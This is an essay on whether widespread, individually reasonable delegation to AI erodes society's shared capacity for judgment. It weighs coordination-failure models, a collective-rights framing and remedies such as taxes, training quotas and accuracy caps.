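# Collective rights and the erosion of human judgment by individually reasonable delegation to AI

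## The argument about delegation and the ideas it uses

People and organisations now let AI systems make many decisions for them, or follow an AI system's recommendation without forming a judgment of their own. Delegation here means both practices. Each act of delegation may be sensible, yet together they may erode a society's shared capacity for judgment, meaning its ability to make decisions without AI, to check the ones AI makes and to reverse the bad ones. The debate about this side effect draws on economics and the philosophy of rights. Some think that people have a joint right to that capacity, which limits what each person may delegate. Others think the problem is an ordinary coordination failure, which should be addressed through rules or taxes without appealing to rights. A third group doubts that there is a problem to fix.

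Suppose a country has a hundred hospitals that each train two radiologists a year. The junior doctors learn largely by reading routine scans while a senior colleague corrects them. Then a good AI system for routine scans comes on the market. A hospital that buys it gets reports sooner, pays less for them and frees its senior radiologists for difficult cases. It may well make fewer mistakes. The juniors lose their practice material, but this hardly matters to the hospital, because most of the doctors it trains leave for other hospitals and it can recruit people trained elsewhere. It could still teach from archived scans, but that would take senior doctors' time and mostly benefit other hospitals. So it buys the system and, we can assume for simplicity, stops training radiologists. The country now gets 198 new radiologists a year instead of 200.

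Once eighty hospitals have done the same, the country gets 40 new radiologists. At some point a hospital will suspect that its AI system is missing a certain kind of tumour and won't find anyone who has read enough scans to tell. No administrator chose this outcome. If any one of the eighty had held back, the country would have had only 42 new radiologists instead of 40.

By the definition above, a radiologist who signs three hundred AI reports in a morning is delegating, even if the hospital says it has delegated nothing because a radiologist signs every report. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control once the job shrinks to quickly endorsing what the machine proposes, and that control depends on whether that person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation*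 (2026) adds that reviewers who get too many verification requests start approving them by rule of thumb. They then hold authority in name only, and in the worst case they are there to absorb the liability.

### The argument in five steps

1. Each act of delegation is reasonable for the person or firm that makes it.
2. Each act slightly reduces a capacity for judgment that others rely on.
3. Together, these acts destroy much of that capacity.
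4. No one would choose that result.
5. So the members' shared interest in the capacity justifies limiting delegation by right.

The first four premises are factual. In premise 1, "reasonable" must mean only that delegating serves the chooser's own aims, given what everyone else is doing. If it meant "beyond moral criticism", premises 1 and 5 would conflict, because premise 5 would forbid conduct that is beyond criticism under premise 1. Premise 4 is about what people would choose if offered the whole outcome as a single option. It could easily be false, since many patients might think faster and cheaper scans are well worth the loss of most radiologists.

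Premise 2 is a claim about what economists call an externality, an effect of a choice on others that the chooser has no reason to consider. Adding up these small losses is not enough to establish Premise 3, because such losses are sometimes reversed. For example, as radiologists become scarce, their pay rises, and some hospital may find it worthwhile to train them again. Premise 3 therefore needs its own evidence that the losses are not reversed, or are reversed too late.

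Premise 5, the moral premise, is strictly a conclusion, and the four factual premises don't entail it. It follows only if we add that the shared interest is important enough to put people under a duty, and that this duty should take the form of a right, even though a training quota or a tax on AI readings might achieve the same result.

### What the shared capacity consists of

The capacity in premise 2 has three parts, which can fail separately. The first is pooled knowledge, which includes textbooks, archives of scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the unwritten know-how of a profession. The second is people with enough training and practice to use that knowledge. The third is institutions through which somebody can reopen a decision, such as a second reading on request, or a contract that lets the hospital switch the system off and a department that could cope without it.

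These parts can be lost at different speeds. An archive can outlast everyone who knows how to interpret it. Trained people are gone within a working lifetime if nobody replaces them as they retire, and a single reorganisation can abolish a second-reading service. A country could own a complete library of radiology and still be unable to check one AI report. A count of experts or textbooks is therefore a poor measure of the whole.

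They also differ as goods. All members of a group can enjoy a public good, none can easily be excluded from it, and one person's use does not diminish it. Knowledge fits that description fairly well, but an individual radiologist does not, because the hospital that employs her keeps her from other hospitals. Everybody does share the assurance that there are enough independent people somewhere to catch a systematic error, and a patient benefits from that even if she never meets any of them.

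In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) uses "capacity dissolution" to describe people gradually losing the ability to explain, contest or repair an output they still receive and rely on. This differs from deskilling, in which a person becomes less able to do a task alone. Capacity dissolution can happen even when specialists keep their skills, performance stays high and there is a formal route of appeal, if people no longer develop the judgment that makes an appeal worthwhile. Yao therefore wants this capacity spread among the people affected by decisions, intermediaries such as clinicians and caseworkers, and professional and public communities. On this view, ten excellent radiologists at a national institute would not be enough, because a patient in a provincial hospital would still have nobody to ask.

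In a conceptual paper, Yao assumes an AI system that carries out every specified task perfectly and lacks only the authority to decide what the tasks should be for. Someone would still have to set the ends, give reasons for them and be able to revise them. So the case for keeping human judgment need not rest on AI systems making mistakes, and better systems would not automatically defeat it.

If the system reads scans flawlessly, the ability to spot a tumour by eye starts to look like the ability to calculate with logarithm tables, one of Yao's examples of things most people have stopped doing. The judgments worth preserving would then be about whom to screen, how many false alarms to tolerate, and when to leave a finding alone. Yao distinguishes dispensable exercises from those worth keeping by asking whether they merely yielded a product or developed judgment. Reading routine scans probably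 does some of each, and a defender of premise 2 has to show that it contributes substantially to judgment and that juniors cannot develop that judgment in some other way.

### From Kahn's railway to enfeeblement

This pattern of reasoning is much older than the present debate. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all seasons and all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had been choosing other transport. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, gave the phenomenon its name in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966).

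Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes the central passage. If a hundred consumers each choose option x, and the market combines their choices into a large decision X, it does not follow that they would have voted for X if asked. The consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses. Each traveller decided about one trip and assumed the train would be there for the next, while the railway made a single decision about the whole line based only on ticket sales.

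Kahn also proposed a test, which compares what each resident would have pledged every year to keep the service available with what he actually spent on tickets. If the pledges exceed the spending, the market has failed to reflect something that people value. The same test could be applied to the hospitals by asking what each would pay annually to keep a national supply of independent radiologists, then comparing the total with the cost of training them. If the total falls short, premise 4 is doubtful, at least for the hospitals. Patients might answer differently.

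Kahn thought that the harms of imperfect regulation had to be weighed against those of the market failure it was meant to correct. In *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917–2010*, their introduction to a collection of essays on his work, Joskow and Noll report that he recognised throughout his career that markets are imperfect, but also held that policies meant to improve them often made things worse. The same caution applies to moving quickly from premise 4 to a remedy, whether a tax or a right.

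In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply this pattern to AI and call it enfeeblement, the gradual erosion of human abilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems. "Each delegation seems rational in isolation," they write, and their examples include navigation, remembering facts and making decisions. Companies and institutions also delegate hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and legal decisions, under pressure from competitors who are automating too. As a result, they argue, society dismantles so much of what it needs to work without AI that turning back becomes practically impossible, even after the danger is clear.

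This version differs in two ways from the Ithaca story, where the travellers noticed at once that the train had gone. Grey and Segerie point out that people who lose judgment may also lose the ability to recognise when an AI recommendation is inappropriate, so the loss can go unnoticed. Yao similarly observes that in institutions the first signs look like improvement, because the essays and discharge summaries get better, and the loss becomes apparent only when somebody has to explain or refuse an output.

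The other addition is feedback. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) sets it out as a loop:

- As AI systems become more capable and cheaper to use, people delegate tasks that they used to do with effort.
- They therefore practise less.
- With less practice, their ability declines.
- Because their ability has declined, it makes sense to delegate still more.

The loop strengthens premise 1 over time in the hospital example. The first hospital buys the AI system because it is convenient, but by the eightieth purchase, hospitals may be buying it because they can no longer hire anyone.

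The literature states premises 2 and 3 clearly but is still some way from establishing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is a textbook chapter that synthesises other people's work, and the point of no return it describes is a scenario without a measured threshold. *The Cognitive Divergence* acknowledges that there is evidence for the separate links, but that no study following people over time has tested the complete loop.

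*The social consequences of AI delegation* frames the issue as a comparison whose result depends on the alternative to AI, the people affected, and the institutions involved. AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who have no professional to turn to. A rural clinic that never had a radiologist takes nothing from the common supply when it lets an AI system read its scans, and its patients gain a great deal. Premise 2 is false of that clinic. It would be hard to defend a limit on delegation that treated the clinic like a teaching hospital.

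### What a right is

Premise 5 depends on the word "right", which philosophers use more narrowly than newspapers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) in breaking familiar rights down into four elements: the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. A claim corresponds to somebody else's duty. If a patient has a claim that a doctor read her scan, the hospital has a duty to her to have a doctor read it. A privilege is the absence of a duty to refrain, so a hospital has the privilege of buying an AI system as long as it owes nobody a duty not to buy one. A power is the ability to change claims and duties. For example, the patient can waive her claim by accepting an AI reading, which releases the hospital from its duty. An immunity protects its holder against other people's powers.

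In these terms, premise 5 proposes replacing the hospital's privilege with a duty. The proposal must also restrict waiver. Suppose every patient had an individual claim to a human reading and could give it up for a faster result. Each would have good reason to do so, for the reason premise 1 gives, and the capacity would disappear without violating anyone's rights. A right meant to protect the capacity must therefore be unwaivable, at least by individual members, meaning that none of them can give up its protection by consent or contract.

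Whether such a thing can be a right depends on what rights are for. On the choice theory, also called the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. Wenar (2020), in *7 Two Theories of Rights*, quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase for the right-holder, "a small scale sovereign". An unwaivable right fits this theory badly because its holder cannot release anyone from the duty. A group right raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to choose for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* cites Adina Preda, a choice theorist, for the view that only organised groups with procedures for collective decisions can hold rights, and the people who may one day need a scan checked are not an organised group.

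On the interest theory, something is a right because it serves the holder's interest. Joseph Raz (1988) gives the standard formulation in *The Nature of Rights*: X has a right if and only if X is capable of having rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of X's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding some other person or persons to be under a duty. The holder doesn't need any control over the duty. Raz gives the example of the right to education, which grounds a duty to provide each individual with educational opportunities, whether he wishes it or not. Anyone defending premise 5 will almost certainly want this theory.

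On Raz's account, a right is the ground of a duty and distinct from it, so one right can support many duties, and conflicting considerations can outweigh any of them. Old rights can also generate new duties when circumstances change. Raz argues that the right to political participation now justifies a duty on governments to publish their plans before they decide, because modern states have such complex bureaucracies. Someone could similarly argue that a familiar interest in being able to contest decisions supports new duties once AI systems make many of those decisions. But the duty in Raz's example was moral and had no counterpart in English law at the time. The right gave Parliament or the courts a reason to impose the duty by law and did not show that they had already done so.

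This explains what premise 5 means but does not show that it is true. Most interests do not ground rights, so an interest theorist still has to show that this interest is sufficient to ground one. Raz's definition also concerns duties that fall on *other* people, but in the hospital case the duty falls largely on the people it protects.

### Which position denies which premise

Some people see the problem as a coordination failure, meaning an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could reach by acting together. They accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5. They would have a regulator either require each hospital to reserve some scans for its juniors or pay hospitals for teaching, and they think this can be justified without a right. Their position depends on premise 4, because there is no coordination failure if people would choose the world with few radiologists and cheap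 scans.

Defenders of a collective right accept all five. In Raz's sense, individuals hold such a right jointly because of an interest they share, and none of them holds it alone. A corporate right, by contrast, belongs to a group as an entity with its own standing. Raz sets three conditions for a collective right, and the interest in retained judgment would have to meet them.

Defenders of individual choice can accept premise 1 and often much of premise 2. They deny premise 3, arguing that capacities shift and recover, or premise 4, arguing that people know what they are giving up. Many would reject premise 5 even if premises 3 and 4 were true, because they think adults may decide for themselves which abilities to give up.

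The collective right depends less on premise 4 than it first seems to. The interest theory bases rights on what is good for people, so a defender could drop the claim that no one would choose the loss and hold that the capacity is in everyone's interest whether or not they want to keep it, as Raz holds about education. The argument would then hold even if most people said in a survey that they did not mind losing the radiologists. But it would also be openly paternalistic, and adults who delegate are not in the same position as children who would rather skip school.

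## The view that this is a coordination failure

Nobody in the hospital example broke a promise. The hospitals had benefited for free from one another's training, but getting used to a benefit does not usually give anyone a claim to it. If a bakery closes, the café next door loses the customers who came for bread, but it has no claim against the baker. On this view, the hospitals were exercising a privilege, in Hohfeld's sense, when they bought the AI system.

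It is also hard to say who wronged whom. The hospitals all did the same thing to one another in roughly equal amounts, so any hospital's complaint against the others would also apply to itself. But they all have a reason to want a rule. If a rule leaves every hospital better off by its own standards, the hospitals' own interests justify it, and a regulator does not first have to settle what rights are or whether groups can hold them.

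Treating the erosion as a coordination failure also helps decide how much delegation to allow. A regulator can, at least in principle, measure the externality and weigh it against what delegation saves. This gives the regulator a reason to charge a teaching hospital for delegating but not a rural clinic.

### A hundred firms with a reason to delegate

Suppose there are 100 firms. A firm that delegates a certain class of decisions saves 10 units, but every firm, including that one, loses 0.3 because the whole industry now has slightly less human judgment to draw on. Delegating therefore leaves a firm 9.7 better off, however many others delegate. When *k* firms have delegated, each of them ends up with 10 − 0.3*k*, and each of the others with −0.3*k*.

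| Firms delegating | Each delegating firm | Each other firm | All firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.7 | −0.3 | −20 |
| 33 | 0.1 | −9.9 | −660 |
| 34 | −0.2 | −10.2 | −680 |
| 99 | −19.7 | −29.7 | −1,980 |
| 100 | −20 | – | −2,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by delegating, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all delegate. While no more than 33 firms have delegated, those firms are better off than before, so an early survey would find satisfied adopters. Once every firm has delegated, each is at −20, but a firm that held out alone would be at −29.7.

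Explaining the table to the firms would not help. Even if they all understood it and signed a pledge not to delegate, each firm could still gain 9.7 by breaking the pledge, even if it trusted the others completely. There has to be a penalty greater than 9.7 for breaking the pledge, such as a fine, a tax or the loss of a licence, and somebody has to impose it.

Any tax above 9.7 stops these identical firms from delegating, but the size of the tax matters when firms differ. Suppose one firm would save 50 by delegating, as a clinic with no specialists might. Its delegation does 30 of damage across the industry, which leaves a net gain of 20. A tax of 29.7, equal to the harm to the other 99 firms, lets that firm delegate and stops the rest. A ban would stop that firm too, and the gain of 20 would be lost.

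The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups in particular have this problem. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises his argument that a member's share of the collective benefit shrinks as the group grows, which increases the temptation to free-ride, and that large organisations have to use some form of coercion to collect contributions. The same effect appears in the example here. If the 30 of damage fell on only two firms, each would bear 15, which is more than the 10 it saves, and neither would delegate. With four firms, each bears 7.5, so it is in each firm's interest to delegate.

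### When each firm will hold on if enough others do

Under different payoffs, retaining judgment is worth 15 to a firm if at least 60 others retain theirs, and 5 otherwise, while delegating is always worth 10. The firms might be hospitals whose radiologists cover for one another and give second opinions, an arrangement that works only if enough hospitals take part.

This is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to retain human judgment if enough others do, and to delegate otherwise. If all 100 firms retain human judgment, each has a payoff of 15, and a firm that switches to delegating drops to 10. If all delegate, each has 10, and a firm that is the only one to return to human judgment drops to 5. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm prefers the first.

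A firm's best choice depends on what it expects other firms to do. If *p* is the probability it assigns to at least 60 others retaining judgment, then retaining its own is worth 15*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 10 it gets from delegating when *p* is above one half. A firm that thinks the others will probably delegate will therefore delegate too, and if enough firms think this, they will be right.

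Enforcement may therefore be unnecessary. Each firm could sign a pledge to retain human judgment, which would take effect only when 61 firms had signed. Signing would carry no risk, and no firm would gain by leaving once the pledge took effect. Even a public register of firms that still train people might be enough.

The arrangement survives if 39 firms leave. If a fortieth leaves, each of the remaining 60 has only 59 others retaining judgment with it, so its payoff drops from 15 to 5 and it has reason to leave too. Better AI also makes the arrangement harder to sustain. If delegating were worth 14, a firm would need to be more than 90% sure that enough others would retain judgment before it did so itself. If delegating were worth more than 15, every firm would delegate and be better off, so there would be no coordination failure.

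The two games differ in whether a firm would still delegate if it were certain that no other firm would. A hospital that can recruit from 99 teaching hospitals probably would, so training looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cover looks more like an assurance game, in which a firm would not delegate if it were sure that the others wouldn't. A voluntary register is therefore unlikely to keep up training, and sending inspectors to enforce mutual cover may waste money.

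### Learning effort and the collapse of knowledge

Both games assume the damage. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives it from how people learn. This working paper is purely theoretical and models AI systems that advise people on their particular case. It separates knowledge of the case from general knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how diseases work and what is wrong with the patient, and in the model, facts about the patient are worthless without the general knowledge.

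Each period runs as follows:

1. A generation inherits a stock of general knowledge, *X*.
2. Each person chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into learning. Effort costs *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so each further unit costs more than the one before.
3. The effort teaches people about their own case and, as a by-product, adds a little to general knowledge.
4. An AI system gives each person further information about the case, with a certain accuracy.
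5. People make their decisions, and the community pools what they have added to general knowledge for the next generation.

Meanwhile the world changes, and some general knowledge goes out of date. The next generation's stock, *X*′, satisfies

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ²

where λ is the amount that a unit of effort adds, *I* is the number of people who pool their knowledge, and Σ² is the speed of change. No single person's effort makes a noticeable difference to *X*′, so nobody takes that effect into account when choosing *e*. This is the externality.

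People with more general knowledge benefit more from studying their own case, so they put more effort into it. Good AI advice reduces that effort because it gives them most of what they would have learned. Each person is better off with the advice, given the knowledge they inherited, but they leave less knowledge for those who come after them.

The long-run outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by an elasticity equal to 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI lowers the community's long-run stock of knowledge, but the stock always returns to a single positive level.

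Above 4, the community's knowledge settles at a high level only if it starts above a threshold. Below that threshold, scarce knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, the reduced effort leaves even less knowledge, and the stock dwindles to zero. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

The number 4 comes from how the model behaves when very little knowledge is left. The effort required to keep a small stock from shrinking is roughly proportional to *X*². The effort people choose is roughly proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* approaches zero, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort required, and the stock keeps shrinking.

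Under a mild technical condition, welfare rises as AI advice gets more accurate, up to a point, and then falls. Improving advice that is already good adds less and less, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm when less of it is left. This rise and fall occurs even where there is no trap. With a low elasticity, welfare still tends to zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Wider pooling has the opposite effect to better advice. It raises effort, general knowledge and welfare, and lowers the threshold. But the AI accuracy that a large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size, *I*, so tolerating each equal increase in accuracy requires multiplying the size of the pool by the same factor.

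### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but doubt that it leads to collapse. Their main objection is that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they will not give up learning just because a machine answers well, though people whose work nobody monitors might. A single elasticity for the whole economy hides this variation, and some professions could be in the trap while others are far from it.

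Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate the elasticity by comparing how much teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times contribute to public knowledge. This would be useful, but it would not show directly whether a profession is above or below the critical value of 4. That value applies to how effort responds to its reward, whereas Kallel and El Louadi define the elasticity as how effort responds to AI accuracy. They acknowledge that their design would not recover the structural quantity in the model, and that short-run responses may differ a lot from long-run ones.

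The missing measurement of the elasticity also matters less to one of the results than the critics suggest. Welfare eventually declines as AI accuracy increases, whether the elasticity is above or below the critical value. A low elasticity would rule out only the trap and its sudden fall. Nobody knows whether any foreseeable AI system comes close to the accuracy at which the decline begins.

The other main objection is to step 4, in which the AI system informs people about their own cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They add a term to the model for the AI's own contribution to general knowledge, which depends on its accuracy. If that contribution is large enough, better AI increases general knowledge and the trap may disappear. AI might also make human effort more useful to others,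 for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension, AI improves the pooling of human knowledge as it becomes more accurate, and their conclusions hold unless pooling improves fast enough. In another, AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge each period, and the decline stops at a low level instead of zero. Neither extension covers the most serious possible challenge to the model, an AI that makes more discoveries of its own as its advice improves.

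That possibility is most plausible where a computer can check the results, as in formal proofs and games. Acemoglu and colleagues defend their baseline only for fields where checking is slow or costly. Cancer screening is probably one of these, since it can take many years to find out whether a policy about whom to screen was right. So the model fits some of the judgments worth preserving in the hospital example better than much of science.

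Kallel and El Louadi raise two further doubts. People may spend the effort they save on harder problems, and so add to general knowledge in another way. People have also predicted since Socrates that new tools would ruin the mind. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this history is weaker evidence than it might seem, because writing and printing left people to do their own reasoning, whereas an AI system can do it for them. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical, non-overlapping generations whose members all want the same things, and thinks a more realistic population would change its stability results.

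### Entry-level work and the contracts that fail

Ide (2025) models overlapping generations in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Novices perform routine tasks, through which they meet experts at random and pick up some of their skill. Much of this skill is tacit, so people learn it by watching and trying and can't fully write it down. When novices become experts, their skill is that of the best expert they met or the quality of an idea of their own, whichever is greater. If machines do the routine tasks instead, novices don't meet experts this way.

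A competitive market in this model automates more entry-level work than is good for society. The outcome depends on the cost of machines and the economy's initial level of skill. If machines are expensive, novices meet many experts and the economy grows fastest. Growth is slower with moderate automation, and if automation is extensive, tacit knowledge erodes and the economy stagnates.

Ide offers a rough calculation of the damage. If firms automate a share *a* of entry-level tasks, annual growth in output per person falls, in percentage points, by

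100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* · *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

Here *g* is the growth rate before the change, which Ide sets at 2%, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, set at 65%. The spread of skill among experts, θ, is 0.5, and *T* is the 20 years that people spend at each career stage. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks then lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35.

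These numbers are small, but they compound. In the 30% case, Ide assumes that AI also brings a one-off productivity gain of 7%. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output about 14% below the path without AI by 2100. Ide stresses that this is not a forecast. The calculation leaves out any speedup in innovation from AI and counts all AI adoption as automation. Tools that help novices avoid mistakes without replacing them would raise output and preserve the learning.

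A junior can pay for training by accepting a lower wage, as apprentices have long done, but only if she can afford the pay cut. Suppose that learning on the job is worth 100 to her over her career, and that a machine would save the firm 60. She would gain by offering the firm slightly more than 60 to keep the job, but if the normal wage is 50 and she needs 30 to live on, she can give up at most 20, so the firm buys the machine. The novices in Ide's model have no savings, and Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, explain that this lack of money, together with a floor on novices' pay, prevents the bargain. If that were the whole problem, training loans might solve it.

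Loans would do less in Afrouzi and colleagues' own model. Its workers acquire skills that are useful throughout an industry, so no single firm has reason to consider how its automation affects the supply of skill. Nor can any single worker offer a wage cut big enough to change a firm's decision. When people can learn a lot on the job, the economy's possible long-run outcomes come in pairs, one with more learning and one with little or none. Cheaper technology helps in the high-learning outcome, because managers use it to create new tasks from which juniors can learn. In the low-learning outcome, it mainly replaces juniors, and learning shrinks towards zero.

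Firms earn about the same profits in both long-run outcomes, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from the worse one. Firms therefore have little reason to give one another any assurance, which makes this different from the assurance game that the two outcomes may suggest. Ide's model is similar in that cheaper machines raise the incomes of today's experts at the expense of later generations.

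Strictly speaking, then, neither result is a coordination failure, because not everyone loses, and this is a difficulty for the view. Its defenders can reply that if automation destroys more than it creates, the losers could in principle compensate the gainers for giving up their gains and still be better off, for instance if a government borrowed now against higher output later. But someone would have to make that bargain on behalf of people who are still at school or not yet born.

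### Checking, and the pull of the majority

Hila is concerned with whether people check AI output. Users try different habits, from working through the reasoning themselves to accepting whatever the system proposes. They switch between these depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. Users who care mainly about how much they produce tend to settle on accepting what the system proposes, and they take longer to discover mistakes when its answers are fluent.

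Hila finds a prisoner's dilemma among large numbers of such users. Each user does best by delegating freely while others check, second best when everyone checks, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by checking alone. Small groups may face an easier problem. Members of a project team that wants a good product do best if everyone discloses their use of AI and records their sources, but anyone who does so alone does worse than if nobody did. A conversation may be enough for the team to agree to do both.

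Hila then describes how delegation can become locked in, adapting a model by the economist Brian Arthur of how inferior technologies survive. The benefit of delegating to each user is

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the cost in effort and *r* the advantage of doing what others do. Past some point, quality falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. Yet *rn* keeps growing, so *U* may hold up while the work gets worse.

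Suppose, using invented numbers, that delegating yields a quality per unit of effort of 10 when few people delegate and 6 when everyone does, while checking always yields 8. Suppose also that doing the same as everyone else is worth another 8. When everyone delegates, each person gets 14, and someone who went back to checking alone would get about 8, so nobody does. But if everyone checked, each would get 16, and a lone delegator would get only about 10.

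Hila calls the result of mass adoption a prisoner's dilemma. With an advantage from conformity this large, however, it is an assurance game, which users could escape if enough of them switched together. The right description depends on the size of that advantage, *r*, which Hila's conceptual paper does not estimate. The paper also treats lock-in as only one possibility. A persistent minority who care about understanding or accuracy might keep up the practice of checking, or institutions might impose rules about sources and disclosure.

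For some tasks, the same incentives can also make people better off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) analyses pairs of people who share the benefits of joint work and can do their part themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. The more people use AI, the worse it performs, because developers train later models on the output of earlier ones. AI still makes people better off for tasks they would otherwise neglect, such as routine transcription. It always makes them worse off when they would otherwise have done the work themselves and AI's quality declines steeply enough that some people continue to do it by hand. The paper's examples of such work include journalism and scientific research. This loss comes from AI getting worse, not from people losing judgment, but it is a further reason to regulate delegation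 by task.

### Taxes, subsidies and training requirements

The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for the harm or pay them to avoid it. Ide suggests taxes on entry-level automation, subsidies for mentoring and training, and incentives to develop AI that complements workers. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. Their ideal policy taxes the profits from automation and subsidises spending on new tasks, at the same rate.

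A tax authority would find this difficult to enforce. The same AI system may both draft routine contracts and help design a new service, and firms would have a strong incentive to report the whole cost as innovation. The right rate also depends on the difference between what a worker's learning is worth to society and what it is worth to the people making the decisions, and nobody's accounts record that difference.

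Subsidies are easier to administer but need public money. In the hundred-firm game, the government would have to pay each firm slightly more than 9.7, or about 970 in total, to prevent a loss of 2,000. It could raise the money from the firms and still leave them far better off, but the levy would have to be compulsory, for Olson's reason. Some of the money in a real subsidy would also go to firms that would have trained people anyway.

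Training requirements can be set through existing institutions. Licensing bodies and professional colleges already set minimum training periods for doctors, and could reserve a share of routine scans for juniors. Acemoglu and colleagues note that such standards make effort less elastic and so reduce the risk of a trap. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of their work, AI would erode collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it.

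Employers lose the savings from delegating, and patients are worse off if juniors are slower or make more mistakes than the machine. Inspectors can count years and scans much more easily than they can assess judgment, and a junior could meet a quota with the AI report open on the next screen. A uniform quota would also be unfair to small hospitals, though regulators could let a hospital pay another to train juniors in its place.

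### Pooling knowledge and self-government

Kallel and El Louadi prefer to strengthen the pooling of human-checked knowledge. This is the least coercive remedy, and in the Acemoglu model it always helps. But people have to write up the cases, verify them and maintain the archive. Because most of the benefit goes to others, they will do too little of this work unless an employer or a public funder pays them. Professional societies and journals could set the standards. Pooling mostly preserves recorded knowledge, however, and does not replace trained people.

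Who does the pooling also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that aggregators that learn from local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, and that replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. Several specialist archives might therefore be better than one AI system trained on every hospital's records.

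Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) challenged the pessimism of Olson's argument. According to Hila, Ostrom found that members of real groups talk and deal with one another repeatedly, and that under those conditions people who return cooperation can do better than people who simply maximise their own gain. A self-governing association of hospitals might agree on training places, publish each member's numbers and restrict shared services to members who keep to the agreement.

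Even a partial association could be worth forming. If 34 of the 100 firms bind themselves to retain judgment and the other 66 delegate, each of the 34 ends up at −19.8, slightly better than the −20 it would have if everyone delegated. Members do better still with every additional firm that joins. But each outsider ends up at −9.8, so every firm would rather that others formed the association.

The association's members need a penalty that falls on the firm that cheats. Excluding that firm from shared services is a better threat than retaliating by delegating to AI, which would hurt every firm in the industry. The association would have to pay for its own monitoring, and members would have to enforce the rules against colleagues. If the members compete commercially, an agreement to limit the use of a technology might also attract the attention of competition authorities.

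### The moratorium and the accuracy cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a more drastic policy for the case where a trap exists. A regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people resume learning and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. Once the stock is safely above the threshold, the regulator allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best for long-run welfare, adding random noise if necessary. If knowledge is plentiful to begin with, the regulator can skip the moratorium.

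The calculation leaves out much of the harm a moratorium would do, because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, and no finite period affects that average. Harm to patients who went without AI advice would not change the result, whether the moratorium lasted one year or thirty.

The regulator would also have to set the cap precisely. In the trap case, α is below 1.25, and for very large communities the best accuracy is 1/α of the level at which knowledge collapses, which is more than 80% of that level. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter would therefore set the cap above the collapse level, and the estimate would depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured.

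Enforcement would be harder still. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that any firm or country that held back alone would fall behind. A general cap would need international regulation, but accuracy has many dimensions and governments have weak means of verifying it across borders. They see better prospects for rules within particular professions and for warnings like those on medicines. Even within medicine, a regulator who imposed the cap would be ordering hospitals to use a system that misses tumours it could have found.

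## The view that people hold a collective right to retained judgment

Defenders of a collective right to retained judgment think a country wrongs people if it lets its last radiologists retire. They reject the view that the erosion of judgment is only a coordination failure, which would mean the country had managed its affairs badly but had not wronged anyone. In their view, a patient whose AI report nobody can check has a complaint against whoever could have preserved the ability to check it and didn't, and she shares that complaint with everyone else who might need a report checked.

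If maintaining the capacity were only a policy goal, the patient would not have that complaint. A minister who aims to maintain two hundred training places a year can drop that goal when money is short or when voters would rather have shorter waiting lists. This may be unwise, but it breaks no duty to the patient. If the patient and her fellow citizens have a right to the capacity, the minister owes it to them to maintain it, and a small gain in convenience does not remove that duty.

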